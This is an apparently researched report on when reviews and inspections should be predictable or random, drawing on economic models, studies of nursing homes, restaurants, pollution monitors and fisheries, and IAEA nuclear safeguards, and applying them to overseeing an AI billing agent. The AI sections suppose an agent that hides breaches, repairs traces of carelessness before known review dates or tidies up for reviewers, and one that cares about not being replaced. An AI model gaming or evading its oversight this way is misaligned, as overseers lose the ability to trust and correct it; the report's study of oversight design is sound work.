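Whether reviews should be predictable also depends on the kind of work. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) describe a result that when an overseer can commit to a schedule, random reviews are best if the agent must avoid a breakdown, and predictable ones if it must achieve a breakthrough.

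In the model behind this result, the agent earns a reward for as long as its project lasts. The project ends with a breakthrough, a breakdown or the agent's dismissal. In the basic version, any carelessness leaves lasting evidence, so a careless agent always fails its next review and the overseer dismisses it. The overseer wants the cheapest review schedule that keeps the agent careful.

Suppose the agent maintains a payment system. If the agent is careless, the system has an even chance of breaking down each week, and if it is careful, the system never breaks down. An overseer who reviews at the end of week 2 will catch a careless agent only if the system has survived until then, which happens with probability 1/4. If she instead tosses a coin to choose between the end of week 1 and the end of week 3, the probability is the average of 1/2 and 1/8, or 5/16. The average review date is the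 same, but a careless agent is more likely to be dismissed. The overseer loses nothing by randomizing, because a careful agent's system always lasts until the review, so she does one review either way.

Now suppose the agent is looking for a new fraud-detection method, and has an even chance of finding one each week if it works but no chance if it is idle. An idle agent's project will still be running whenever the review comes, so setting the date by coin toss makes dismissal no more likely. But a working agent may finish before the review, in which case the overseer doesn't have to carry it out. The probability that she has to is 1/4 if the review is set for the end of week 2, and 5/16 if the date is set by coin toss. The random date therefore increases her expected number of reviews without giving the agent any more reason to work.

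The way the agent misbehaves therefore determines how it responds to an uncertain punishment date. If its carelessness causes breakdowns, the agent acts as if it were impatient, because it may not be there for a late review. The prospect of an early review then frightens it much more than the prospect of a late one reassures it, so an uncertain date deters it better than a predictable one. If its idleness prevents a breakthrough, the project continues, and a late punishment weighs almost as much as an early one.

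More generally, let *g* be the rate at which work brings breakthroughs, *f* the rate at which carelessness brings breakdowns, and *r* the discount rate. A review planned for time *T* has weight *X* = e^(−(*g*+*r*)*T*) in the overseer's expected costs. The agent's expected loss from failing that review is proportional to e^(−(*f*+*r*)*T*), which equals *X* raised to the power (*f* + *r*)/(*g* + *r*). If *g* is larger than *f*, this power is below one and the curve of loss against *X* bends downwards, so a spread of dates gives a smaller average loss than a fixed date with the same average cost. If *f* is larger, the curve bends upwards and the spread gives a larger average loss. If the two rates are equal, fixed and random dates with the same average cost give the same average loss.

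Suppose that without reviews, carelessness would be worth twice as much to the agent as careful work. The best random schedule then costs 50% more than the best fixed one if *g* + *r* is twice *f* + *r*, and 17% less if *g* + *r* is half *f* + *r*.

A single coin toss wouldn't work in practice, because an agent that had no review in week 1 would know that none was coming until week 3. The best random schedule uses a constant hazard rate, so there is never a period when the agent knows it won't be reviewed.

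When carelessness only sometimes leaves evidence, an agent that has just passed a review will probably pass another one soon after. This favours spacing reviews out, and fixed dates remain best even for maintenance work unless the threat of breakdowns is strong enough. In that case, the best schedule again starts with a quiet period, at the end of which there may be a review, and then reviews arrive at a constant hazard rate. Varas and colleagues found the same pattern, but in their case the quiet period protected the value of information. If the agent can quickly repair the traces of its carelessness, random timing is best, because an agent that knew the date could neglect the work and repair the traces just before the review.

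### An overseer who cannot commit

In the models so far, the overseer follows her schedule even when a review seems pointless. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of Achim and Knoepfle's paper, drops this assumption. In its model, the agent's work is either compliant or not, and this state persists until a change arrives. The agent observes the state and reports it, but the overseer can verify it only through a review.

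In the equilibrium that is best for the overseer, an agent that reports compliance pays nothing and is reviewed at fixed intervals. If it reports a breach, it pays a penalty immediately, then a steady charge until it reports that it has fixed the problem. Reviews stop during this time because the overseer has no reason to check an agent that admits a breach. When the agent returns to compliance, the review cycle restarts. An agent that hides a breach and fails a review receives the largest possible penalty.

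The penalty for admitting a breach rises as the next review approaches. Otherwise the agent could wait, try to fix the problem before the review, and report it only if the fix failed. The penalty for confessing early has to be low enough to make confessing worthwhile.

Fixed dates are best here because the agent can see whether the overseer keeps them. Suppose the engineer plans to draw a date between week 2 and week 6. If the draw gives week 2, she could skip the review and pretend it gave week 6, and the agent couldn't tell. To keep her honest, later reviews would have to leave her worse off in some other way, by just enough to make her indifferent between all the dates. But then she would do equally well by always reviewing at week 2, the earliest possible date. Wagner and Knoepfle show that she can do this and still keep the agent honest and careful, so she gains nothing from the randomness.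 If she announces week 2 and misses it, the agent notices at once and stops making an effort, so she has a reason to carry out the review even though she already expects its result.

An overseer who can commit to a review policy needs fewer reviews if they are random. Suppose changes arrive once every four weeks on average, and full effort keeps the billing agent in compliance after 80% of them. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by 1 a week, the agent discounts the future by about 5% a week, and the most it can lose is 40. By Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas, an overseer who cannot commit must review every 2.9 weeks while the agent reports compliance. One who can commit to a constant hazard rate needs a review only every 6.7 weeks on average. The fixed schedule requires more frequent reviews partly because the penalty for confessing rises from zero just after a review to about 7 just before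 the next. An agent that expects these penalties has less left to lose, so the threat of failing a review motivates it less.

Wagner and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random reviews credible. One is to separate planning from execution. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that decides on an audit doesn't have to do it. The other is for an overseer with many agents to review a fixed number in each period and publish the results. If a company runs 100 billing agents and reviews ten a week, each agent has a 10% chance of being reviewed that week, and anyone can check that ten reports appeared.

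### Why the answers differ

| Model | What a review reveals | What the agent can lose | Predictable reviews are best when | Random reviews are best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazear | conduct in the period reviewed | a penalty for each violation found | reviews are too few to deter violations everywhere | reviews are frequent enough to do so |
| Varas and colleagues | the current state of the work | reputation | the overseer mainly wants information | incentives matter most |
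| Breakthroughs and breakdowns | past carelessness | the rest of the project | work brings breakthroughs | work prevents breakdowns |
| Wagner and Knoepfle | whether the agent's report is true | money or an equivalent | the overseer cannot commit | the overseer can commit |

The models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Lazear's model, the overseer has a fixed number of reviews and tries to prevent as many violations as she can. In the others, the overseer wants full effort, and the models calculate how many reviews that requires. When Lazear's overseer has few reviews, announcing them can prevent the most violations, even though random timing would be better if she had more.

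The models also differ in how the overseer learns about the quality of the work. In Varas and colleagues' model, she needs reviews to find out, which favours regular dates. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the agent reports it truthfully, so regular dates lose that advantage. The case for random timing is therefore stronger when the overseer can commit, impose penalties and rely on the agent's reports. But an agent cannot report errors it hasn't noticed, so regular reviews keep some of their value as a source of information.

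### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

An employee fears dismissal because it ends their salary. It is unclear whether the billing agent loses anything if the company replaces it with another system, though it might if it has aims that it can pursue only while running. If it is indifferent to replacement, the threat of dismissal cannot make it careful, whatever the review schedule. Reputation and fines also work only on an agent whose choices depend on them. If the agent has no such concerns, reviews can still inform the engineer and let her correct mistakes, and fixed dates are best in that case, according to Varas and colleagues' model.

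Even then, fixed review dates are safe only if the reviews show her the agent's ordinary work. If the agent habitually tidies up before reviews, random ones will give her a more accurate picture. She also still needs random checks for violations whose evidence fades.

Some kinds of review work even if the agent fears nothing. In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, the agent works to reduce the number of adverse events, and monitoring ensures effort while it lasts. The overseer schedules monitoring and payments based on when past events occurred. Similarly, an engineer could approve each invoice herself for a few days after a run of customer complaints. This would limit the harm even if the agent didn't care about payments or dismissal, as long as she could recognise bad invoices.

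Discounting is also hard to translate. Training methods often use a discount factor, but they apply it to steps rather than weeks. Suppose the billing agent takes 1,000 steps in twelve weeks and gives each later step 99% of the weight of the one before. A penalty one week away would then carry 43% of its full weight, and one four weeks away only 3.5%. If fixed reviews were four weeks apart, the agent would have almost no reason to take care right after each one. At a constant hazard rate with the same average interval, a penalty at the next review would always carry about 23% of its full weight. The case for random reviews is therefore stronger when the agent is very impatient, even for some work that aims at a breakthrough. An impatient overseer has the opposite effect. Varas and colleagues found that fixed dates become best if the overseer's discount rate exceeds the agent's by more than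 the rate at which quality changes.

However, nobody can infer a deployed agent's discount rate from its training settings. The agent may not weigh future penalties at all, or it may pursue a distant goal very patiently. If its incentives depend on steps, the engineer should also schedule reviews by the amount of work done. Varas and colleagues mention a similar practice in aviation, where some aircraft checks fall due every 400 to 600 flight hours, so time on the ground doesn't count toward the interval.

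During training, developers can give both terms a definite meaning. They choose the discount factor, and they can end a simulated deployment when the agent fails a review, so that it loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. They can then use the models to help decide how to time the simulated reviews. The models cannot establish whether the resulting habits persist in real deployments, so that has to be tested empirically.

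Whether a task fits the breakthrough or the breakdown case also depends on what can end the project. Billing looks like maintenance, which would favour random reviews, but only if carelessness can end the project before a review does. The company might, for example, shut the agent down after a flood of complaints about false invoices. If customers pay without noticing, carelessness causes no breakdown, and the argument for random dates no longer holds. An agent searching for a new fraud-detection method fits the breakthrough case better, but only if success ends its project. If the company immediately gives it another problem, it loses nothing by finishing early, and the case for fixed dates is weaker.

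Commitment is the easiest assumption for an AI deployment to meet, because the reviews can be left to a scheduling program. But the agent must also have reason to believe the program is running. If the agent cannot check and has no experience of earlier reviews, Wagner and Knoepfle's argument for visible, regular dates still applies.

These difficulties are smaller when the party under review is the company that develops the AI. Companies have revenue, reputations and plans for future years, so the economic models fit them more directly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers four ways to time outside assessments of developers: at the developer's discretion, periodically, after particular events, and through unannounced random spot checks. It warns that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate documents or influence staff before the assessors arrive. It also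 suggests combining periodic reviews with further reviews when the risk changes materially. However, the developer would have to tell the assessors about such a change, which gives the developer back some control over the timing.

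## How inspected people and firms respond to timing

Models of motivation assume that an inspected party works harder when a review is likely and slackens when none is due. This is hard to check because inspectors usually see the party's conduct only during an inspection. Researchers have therefore used payrolls, satellite images and the notes of undercover shoppers as a second record of what happens between inspections.

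### Nursing homes between inspections

State agencies inspect American nursing homes for the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Inspectors arrive without notice, but they have to visit each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. They stay about five days and can cite a home for more than 200 kinds of violation. Their findings count the most toward the star rating the government publishes for each home.

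*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) measures how predictable these visits are using the hazard rate, which is the chance of an inspection in a given week if none has happened since the last one. This chance stays close to zero for about 35 weeks after an inspection and then climbs steeply. About 74% of inspections take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one, so a manager who remembers the last visit has a good idea of whether the next is near. The time since the last visit also helps predict inspections of New York restaurants, American mines, public housing and drug manufacturers.

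Gandhi and colleagues measured nursing homes' effort using daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and signs of how the homes treated their residents, such as how many received antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use as a restraint. They compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle. Effort jumps in the week of the inspection and declines over the next 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to see whether the home has corrected its violations. It stays low in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes more likely. It rises sooner in states with shorter cycles, which suggests that the homes are responding to the risk of inspection. For-profit homes respond more than non-profit ones.

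Patients' survival follows the same pattern. In Medicare records from 2013 to 2019, patients in the middle of the cycle, when effort was low, were the least likely to survive the next four weeks. Mortality was 5.4% lower when effort was one standard deviation higher. Homes do not seem to have produced this pattern by admitting healthier people when they expected inspectors, because the survival chances that Gandhi and colleagues predicted from patients' health before admission hardly changed over the cycle. The pattern was also much the same when the researchers followed patients for a year, so the inspections did not merely postpone deaths by a few weeks.

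The first small increases in inspection risk raise effort more than later ones, so the same total risk produces more effort when spread evenly over time. Suppose a home's extra effort equals the square root of its weekly inspection risk in per cent. If the risk is zero for half the year and 4% a week for the other half, extra effort averages 1. If the risk is 2% a week all year, extra effort averages 1.4 with the same number of inspections.

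Gandhi and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a model in which each home weighs the expense of effort against a better inspection result. Inspection results depend mostly on recent work, with a weight of 75% on the current week, 19% on the week before, and about 6% on all earlier weeks together. A home that neglected its residents in spring can therefore do well in an autumn inspection. In the model, sudden staffing changes are also expensive, which explains why homes start to prepare weeks ahead.

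They then simulated three ways to time the inspections and compared each with no inspections. "Information" in the table is the share of the regulator's uncertainty about quality that inspections remove.

| Timing | Lives saved a year, current number of inspections | Lives saved a year, 25% more inspections | Information, current number of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same week in every cycle | 771 | 973 | 56.3% |
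| Current timing | 886 | 1,112 | 56.3% |
| Constant hazard rate | 978 | 1,225 | 54.8% |

Unpredictable timing saves 92 more lives a year than current timing, about as many as 10% more inspections would save. But the regulator loses 1.5 percentage points of information, because some homes go a long time without a visit. It would have to value each point at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current timing. Varas and colleagues had predicted this trade-off between incentives and information, and the loss of information is small here. Extra inspections also save more lives when homes can't predict them. Adding 25% saves 247 more lives a year if the chance of a visit is the same every week, but only 202 if every home knows its week.

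These gains come from a simulation, which assumes that managers would understand the new risk and adjust to it. An earlier version of the paper put the gain from unpredictability at about 12% instead of 10% (summarised in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Gandhi and colleagues directly observed staffing and survival rising and falling over the cycle, so that evidence is firmer.

### A few hours' warning

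The nursing homes had months to work out when inspectors might come, but even a few hours' warning can change what an inspector finds. Many casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas contain several restaurants, and a health inspector often checks more than one in a single visit. The first restaurant gets little warning, while the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used this difference to study 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and early 2020.

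A restaurant received 21% more demerits when inspectors checked it first in a visit than when they checked it later. They also cited it for 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to illness or injury. The difference was concentrated in violations that staff could fix quickly. Makofske tested whether the difference arose because inspectors started with the restaurants they suspected most, or because they grew tired and missed more later on, and found little support for either explanation.

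Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found a smaller effect in 9,545 inspections of 1,913 Los Angeles County food businesses that shared a building with others. When a business was the only one in its building inspected that day, inspectors found about 8% more violations and 16% more of the most serious ones. The records did not show the order of inspections, so the comparison group included businesses that were inspected first and also had no warning. The true effect is therefore probably larger.

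In Las Vegas, inspectors found about 24% fewer critical violations when restaurants had warning (about 100 for every 131 found without it). If an announced date let the billing agent conceal a violation with the same 24% probability, the expected delay with two announced reviews would rise from four weeks to about 4.8, just under the engineer's five-week limit. But the restaurants had at most a few hours' warning, while an agent that knew the date from the start would have weeks.

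An unannounced inspection can also change conduct after it begins. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examines visits to 1,984 hospitals by the Joint Commission, which accredits them. It compares patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted up to three weeks before or after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

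The effect is small and its lower bound is close to zero, but it was larger than 99.5% of the effects Barnett and colleagues found when they shuffled the inspection dates at random. They could not tell what the hospitals did differently, since measures such as infection rates and patient safety did not change significantly. Nursing homes react more visibly: staffing rises on the day inspectors arrive, and the increase lasts about four days. Records from before the visit are therefore a better guide to how a place normally runs than what inspectors see while they are there.

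### Visits that are meant to teach

Some regulators announce inspections so that managers can prepare and learn. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2020) examined 1,314 restaurant inspections in Minneapolis between 2001 and 2003. At routine inspections after an announced one, inspectors cited critical violations less often in two categories of food safety, one of which was whether the person in charge knew how to prevent foodborne disease. Unlike a kitchen cleaned for an inspector, which may soon be dirty again, this knowledge lasts until the next visit.

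The result rests on only 157 inspections that followed an announced visit, and an unannounced visit with the same advice might have worked as well. Northern Nevada Public Health's *Announced Inspections* describes a programme that uses both kinds of visit. The agency emails restaurants with complex cooking processes up to seven days before their first routine inspection of the year. It does not announce any later inspections, including those that follow a complaint.

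### Published dates and movable dates

Many American monitors of particle pollution run only one day in six, because daily measurement costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes each year's calendar in advance, so anyone can know the exact dates. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares the air around 1,193 of these sites on days with and without measurement, using satellite data from 2001 to 2013.

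Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Areas around sites that measured every day showed no such gap. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests someone had been holding pollution down on those days rather than shifting it to other days.

A foreseeable date mattered most where a bad reading would do the most damage and where polluters could easily adjust. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard, and it vanished when pollution was far below that standard. It also tended to be large where many people worked in wood-product manufacturing. Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they may find it easy to postpone work, whereas a coal power station often runs around the clock. Cities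 may have helped too, since they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy on a day when the monitors were running.

Zou also found that the gap at sites that measured every third day was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, so doubling the frequency might remove most of the problem. But regulators often measure more frequently in more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites may differ in other ways. Zou did detect a significant response around the every-third-day sites that were far from any daily monitor. Measuring more often on a public schedule is therefore not a dependable remedy.

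Zou says a random schedule would be hard to run because staff have to collect the filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. The EPA could draw random dates a year ahead, but the local governments that operate the monitors would know the dates and might share them with polluters.

Local agencies can foresee a measurement date and can also skip it, as some seem to have done around pollution alerts in the study by Mu and colleagues. The agencies could not choose the measurement dates, but they could decide which ones counted by skipping bad days. In Jersey City, the monitor recorded less data on both the day before an alert and the day itself, as one would expect if the agency acted on its own forecast. Mu and colleagues checked whether bad weather could have caused gaps like these by training several machine-learning models to predict missing days from the weather. None did better than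 guessing that no day would be missing.

Under the rules, agencies risked little when days of data were missing. A county with too little data becomes "unclassifiable", which the EPA treats in practice like meeting the standard, although it can still find a violation if the remaining measurements are bad enough. Mu and colleagues estimate that, for each suspicious monitor, the county missed out on cleaner air worth about $67 million in health benefits.

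A city that could not move its monitoring dates needed cleaner air at least one day in six to get a good reading, while an agency that could skip a monitoring day could get one without any cleaner air. The two studies cover different monitors and do not compare the rules directly, but together they suggest that a fixed date, even a public one, guarantees some compliance that a movable date does not.

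### Changing timing and frequency separately

Most of these studies did not randomise the timing of inspections, and few can separate the effect of predictable inspections from the effect of infrequent ones. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomised the timing and separated the two effects in an experiment with Chile's fisheries agency. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, each September while it reproduces. Vendors sell it in open-air markets and move between neighbourhoods in groups, called circuits, on fixed days of the week. In 2015, vendors caught selling hake during the ban lost the fish and had to pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

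The agency sent inspectors to 83 of the experiment's 106 circuits, on a regular weekly schedule in 39 and on days that the researchers varied at random in 44. Of the same 83, 49 received one visit a week and 34 received several. Undercover shoppers tried to buy hake in all 106 circuits, so the researchers could see sales that the inspectors missed.

Regular visits became less effective over time, as vendors learned the schedule and moved their sales to other days and markets. Unpredictable visits were harder to evade, but the agency had more trouble organising them because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

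Visiting vendors once a week reduced illegal fish sales more than visiting them several times a week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit makes the next seem more likely, which discourages selling, but also shows the vendor how inspectors search, which helps the vendor hide the fish. Over a month, the second effect can outweigh the first.

In the model's simulations, frequent visits do better than infrequent ones at first, worse for a while as vendors learn, and better again once vendors have little left to learn. The experiment lasted only for the month of the ban, so it could not test that last stage. The result also depends on inspectors searching in the same way each time. If they changed their methods between visits, vendors would learn less from each one. The model's results match Lazear's on one point. If there are too few inspections to deter sales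 everywhere, it is better in the long run to concentrate them on one market, even though vendors will notice.

Other audit experiments give more evidence about the likelihood of review than about its timing. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction, officials told some villages that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was 4%. Olken measured missing spending as the gap between what villages reported spending and what engineers estimated the roads had cost. The certain audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, even though the villages knew it was coming. Roads are well suited to announced reviews because an auditor can dig up a finished road and measure its materials.

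Brazil's federal government chose municipalities for audit by public lottery. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared previously audited municipalities with others being audited for the first time. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited ones. The researchers attributed this mainly to officials there having come to expect more serious legal consequences. Because the lottery made audits unpredictable for every municipality, the comparison measures the effect of a past audit rather than of unpredictability.

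### Choosing whom to inspect

An overseer can also decide whom to review more often, and that choice can matter more than adding reviews. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in India, which doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and could not direct the extra visits to those it suspected. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, as Makofske notes, but compliance rose only slightly.

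Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that inspectors chose. When the regulator decided which factories to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ones ten times. In the researchers' model, the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

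This is strong evidence against spreading reviews evenly when the overseer has a good idea of where the problems are. The experiment randomised which factories received extra visits, not whether factories could foresee the visits, so it is not evidence against unpredictable timing. An overseer can give a suspected violator a higher hazard rate and still keep the dates secret.

Suppose a company runs 100 billing agents for twelve weeks and can do 200 random reviews. If it divides them evenly, each agent gets two on average, and the company has a 15% chance of catching a brief violation whose evidence lasts seven days. If it has reason to suspect ten agents, it can give each an average of eight reviews and divide the other 120 among the rest. Its chance of catching such a violation rises to 49% for the suspected agents and falls to about 11% for the others.

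The gain from targeting depends on how accurate the overseer's suspicions are. Makofske warns that a regulator that targets firms with bad records may end up pursuing those least able to foresee an inspection, while worse offenders with more warning keep clean records. The overseer should therefore base her targeting on surprise reviews or on evidence that the inspected party doesn't control, such as customer complaints. She also has to keep reviewing the parties she trusts often enough to find out if she is wrong about them.

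## How nuclear inspectors schedule their visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the time between inspections according to the violation it wants to catch. It estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon parts, and tries to inspect often enough to detect this in time. American nursing homes, by contrast, all have the same maximum interval between inspections, regardless of what might go wrong there.

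### Significant quantities, conversion times and detection goals

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections under a standard agreement from the early 1970s. Its aim is the timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreement did not define "timely" or "significant quantities" in numbers. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts how an advisory group of technical experts proposed numerical values in 1977. The IAEA adopted them as planning guidelines, not as requirements.

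A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. Estimates of this time assume that the state has already built the facilities, rehearsed the process with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon. Each class of material has a detection goal, which determines how often inspectors should visit.

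| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh fuel or other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time, which Cochran finds puzzling. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state that knew the dates of monthly inspections could divert metal the day after one visit and finish the parts about three weeks before the next. Cochran adds that even detection within ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy. He also says that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

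Inspectors can also arrive on time and miss a diversion. At German stores for used fuel, inspectors came every three months, mainly to check a sample of the seals on the casks. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, checking one seal takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two or three hours for this, enough for 24 to 36 seals. In a store with 100 casks, a single broken seal would go unnoticed on such a visit 64–76% of the time. If the seals were the only check, a diversion that began right after the annual inventory would go undetected for seven or eight months on average. If inspectors also reviewed camera recordings, and that review independently missed half of all diversions, the average would fall to between four and five months.

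### Who controls the date

Under the standard agreement, the IAEA chooses when to inspect. It must usually give a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours where the material is more sensitive, but it may make some routine inspections without notice. When the IAEA reviewed its powers in the 1990s, it concluded that the agreement already allowed unannounced visits to agreed points in declared plants. A protocol drafted at the time also let inspectors already at a site ask to see any other place on it at two hours' notice. Sanborn and Lu trace these changes in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*.

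Advance notice helps an operator only if the operator can change something before the inspector arrives. For the German stores, the IAEA planned to give 24 hours' notice of random inspections so that Euratom's inspectors could join them. It gives short notice instead of arriving unannounced where cameras cover the time between the notification and the visit. On arrival, the inspector reviews the recordings to check that nobody moved anything.

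The operator still has some influence over inspections. It keeps the records that inspectors check against the material, and it decides when material enters or leaves the plant. Safety rules also restrict access. Managers of fuel stores want as few visits as possible, because everyone who enters receives some radiation, and checking the older metal seals meant riding a lifting platform to the top of a six-metre cask. The state has the most influence, because inspectors cannot enter unless it lets them in.

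### Why the IAEA turned to random inspections

By the 1980s, the IAEA had more plants to inspect each year and a budget that barely grew. It could not drop the plants it considered harmless, because its principle was to treat all plants of the same type alike. Petit, whom Sanborn and Lu discuss, argued in 1987 that inspectors would need to cover twice as much material per day of work. He proposed drawing inspection activities by lot, which would treat every plant alike even though inspectors would not visit them all equally often.

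The first formal agreement on random inspections concerned plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Such a plant could make low-enriched reactor fuel while inspectors are present and highly enriched uranium after they leave. The operators wanted to keep inspectors away from the centrifuge halls, which contain commercial secrets. In 1983, a six-country project settled on an average of four to twelve unannounced visits to the halls each year. The number for each plant depended partly on how quickly its operator could rearrange the centrifuges.

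The timing of these visits has been less critical since 1995, when IAEA inspectors began wiping surfaces in the plants and analysing the particles they collect. Enrichment almost always releases a few particles, and these remain long enough for a visit to reveal highly enriched uranium that the operator made and removed earlier.

Experts whom the IAEA consulted in 1991 accepted random inspections in principle but worried about carrying them out. The inspectorate would have to keep its plans confidential, inspectors' morale might suffer, and nobody was sure how to report on a plant that had not been selected. Researchers also disagreed about whether random inspections helped. Canty and Avenhaus found in 1991 that random dates shortened the average time to detection, but Sanborn found a year later that they did not. Canty and Avenhaus had assumed that the operator must choose when to act before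 the year begins, while Sanborn let it decide during the year, as it saw inspections take place. Silent and visible reviews differ in the same way in the detection-delay models.

### Fuel plants and the mailbox

Plants that make reactor fuel pose a different problem, because the material keeps moving. Inspectors who came every six to eight weeks, as they did at the German plant in Lingen, could not measure a cylinder of uranium that arrived and went into production between two visits. They could check the operator's record of it, but the operator could have written that record after seeing which items the inspectors measured.

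Gordon and Sanborn proposed a remedy in 1984, later known as the mailbox. When a cylinder arrives, the operator enters its contents in a record it cannot change afterwards. The operator then keeps the cylinder available for an agreed time, called the residence time. The inspectorate draws up possible inspection dates so that every cylinder is present on at least one of them, and chooses the actual dates at random. The operator must therefore decide whether to lie about a cylinder before it knows whether anyone will measure it.

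If inspections can fall on only one date a week and every item stays for a week, eight inspections in 26 weeks give a false entry an 8/26, or 31%, chance of being checked. But an item that stays for only three days can arrive and leave between two possible dates, and a false entry for it then has no chance of being checked. An operator that could work out the possible dates would know which entries were safe to falsify.

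The IAEA tried random inspections at three fuel plants, with mixed results. At a General Electric plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, inspectors came at two hours' notice but had no working mailbox, and they missed their goal of covering all the material that flowed through the plant. At a Westinghouse plant in 1993, the operator faxed its declarations to the IAEA and entered them in a tamper-resistant computer on site. Inspectors made eight random visits in about six months. The trial largely succeeded, though a small percentage of items left the plant before inspectors could check them.

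In a trial at the ABB Atom plant in Sweden, the operator could declare a week's work in advance, and inspectors reached the production area within 30 minutes of asking. Almost all the material was available for checks, so it no longer mattered if some stayed at the plant only briefly. However, the operator could have substituted material from one customer's order for another's, and the inspectors lacked the resources to measure enough samples. The trial's report was still optimistic, and the operator preferred the new arrangement.

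Japan later routinely used random inspections with a mailbox at its fuel plants. Kumakura argues in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that the number of visits there should reflect how much their unpredictability deters, as well as how much material they cover. He bases this on a game-theory model in which the inspector commits to a strategy first.

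### The 20% rule

In some random inspection schemes, inspectors don't visit every plant, but any plant may be chosen for a visit. The IAEA and Euratom agreed on such a scheme for stores of used reactor fuel in the European Union. Avenhaus and Krieger found the agreed procedure unclear and reconstructed it as a rule that yields the agreed numbers. Under this rule, the IAEA makes just enough random visits in a country each year to give every store at least a 20% chance of being visited. Most countries had so few stores that a single visit was enough.

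Germany had 16 stores. If the IAEA made three visits, all to different stores, each store's chance of a visit would be 3/16, or just under 19%. A fourth visit to another store would raise it to 25%. Avenhaus and Krieger first allowed up to three visits to the same store and treated every way of dividing the four visits as equally likely. Of the 3,860 ways, 815 include any given store, so its chance of a visit is 21%. In about 6% of the ways, one store receives three of the four visits. They considered three visits to one store unreasonable, so they limited each store to two.

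The scheme saves work. Under the older arrangement, IAEA inspectors visited each of the 16 stores three times a year between the annual inventories, or 48 times in total. The scheme replaces these with four random visits across all the stores, a 92% reduction. Including the inventories, the total falls from 64 visits a year to 20.

Most of the saving comes from inspecting less. The lottery only ensures that no operator knows its store has been left out. At 21% a year, years with a random visit would be nearly five years apart on average for each store. An operator that broke a seal right after the annual inventory would face a 20% chance of a visit during the year. Even if that visit came halfway through the year and was certain to find the broken seal, detection would take 10.8 months on average. The detection goal for used fuel is three months, although the IAEA accepts longer delays in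 countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material. Euratom also planned its own interim visit to each store every year, which would shorten the delay considerably.

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the agreement gives no reason for the figure of 20%. They also note that choosing stores by lot and then planning each one separately overlooks that the opponent is the state, not the company that runs a store. The treaty binds the state, which could divert material from whichever store suited it. A model of the whole country would have to compare 193,860 inspection plans, which they thought too many for standard methods.

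### Evidence of how much random timing saves

Other published savings come from a different reform, the "zone approach", in which the IAEA treats several plants as one and takes all their inventories at the same time. It then no longer has to verify shipments between them. A trial in South Korea roughly halved the inspection work at a fuel plant, and a study of a conversion plant, three fuel plants and 21 reactors estimated a saving of about 30%. In Canada, simultaneous inventories required eight extra inspection days a year, while verifying the shipments would have taken 250 to 1,000. Simultaneous inventories also prevent "borrowing", in which an operator moves material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice.

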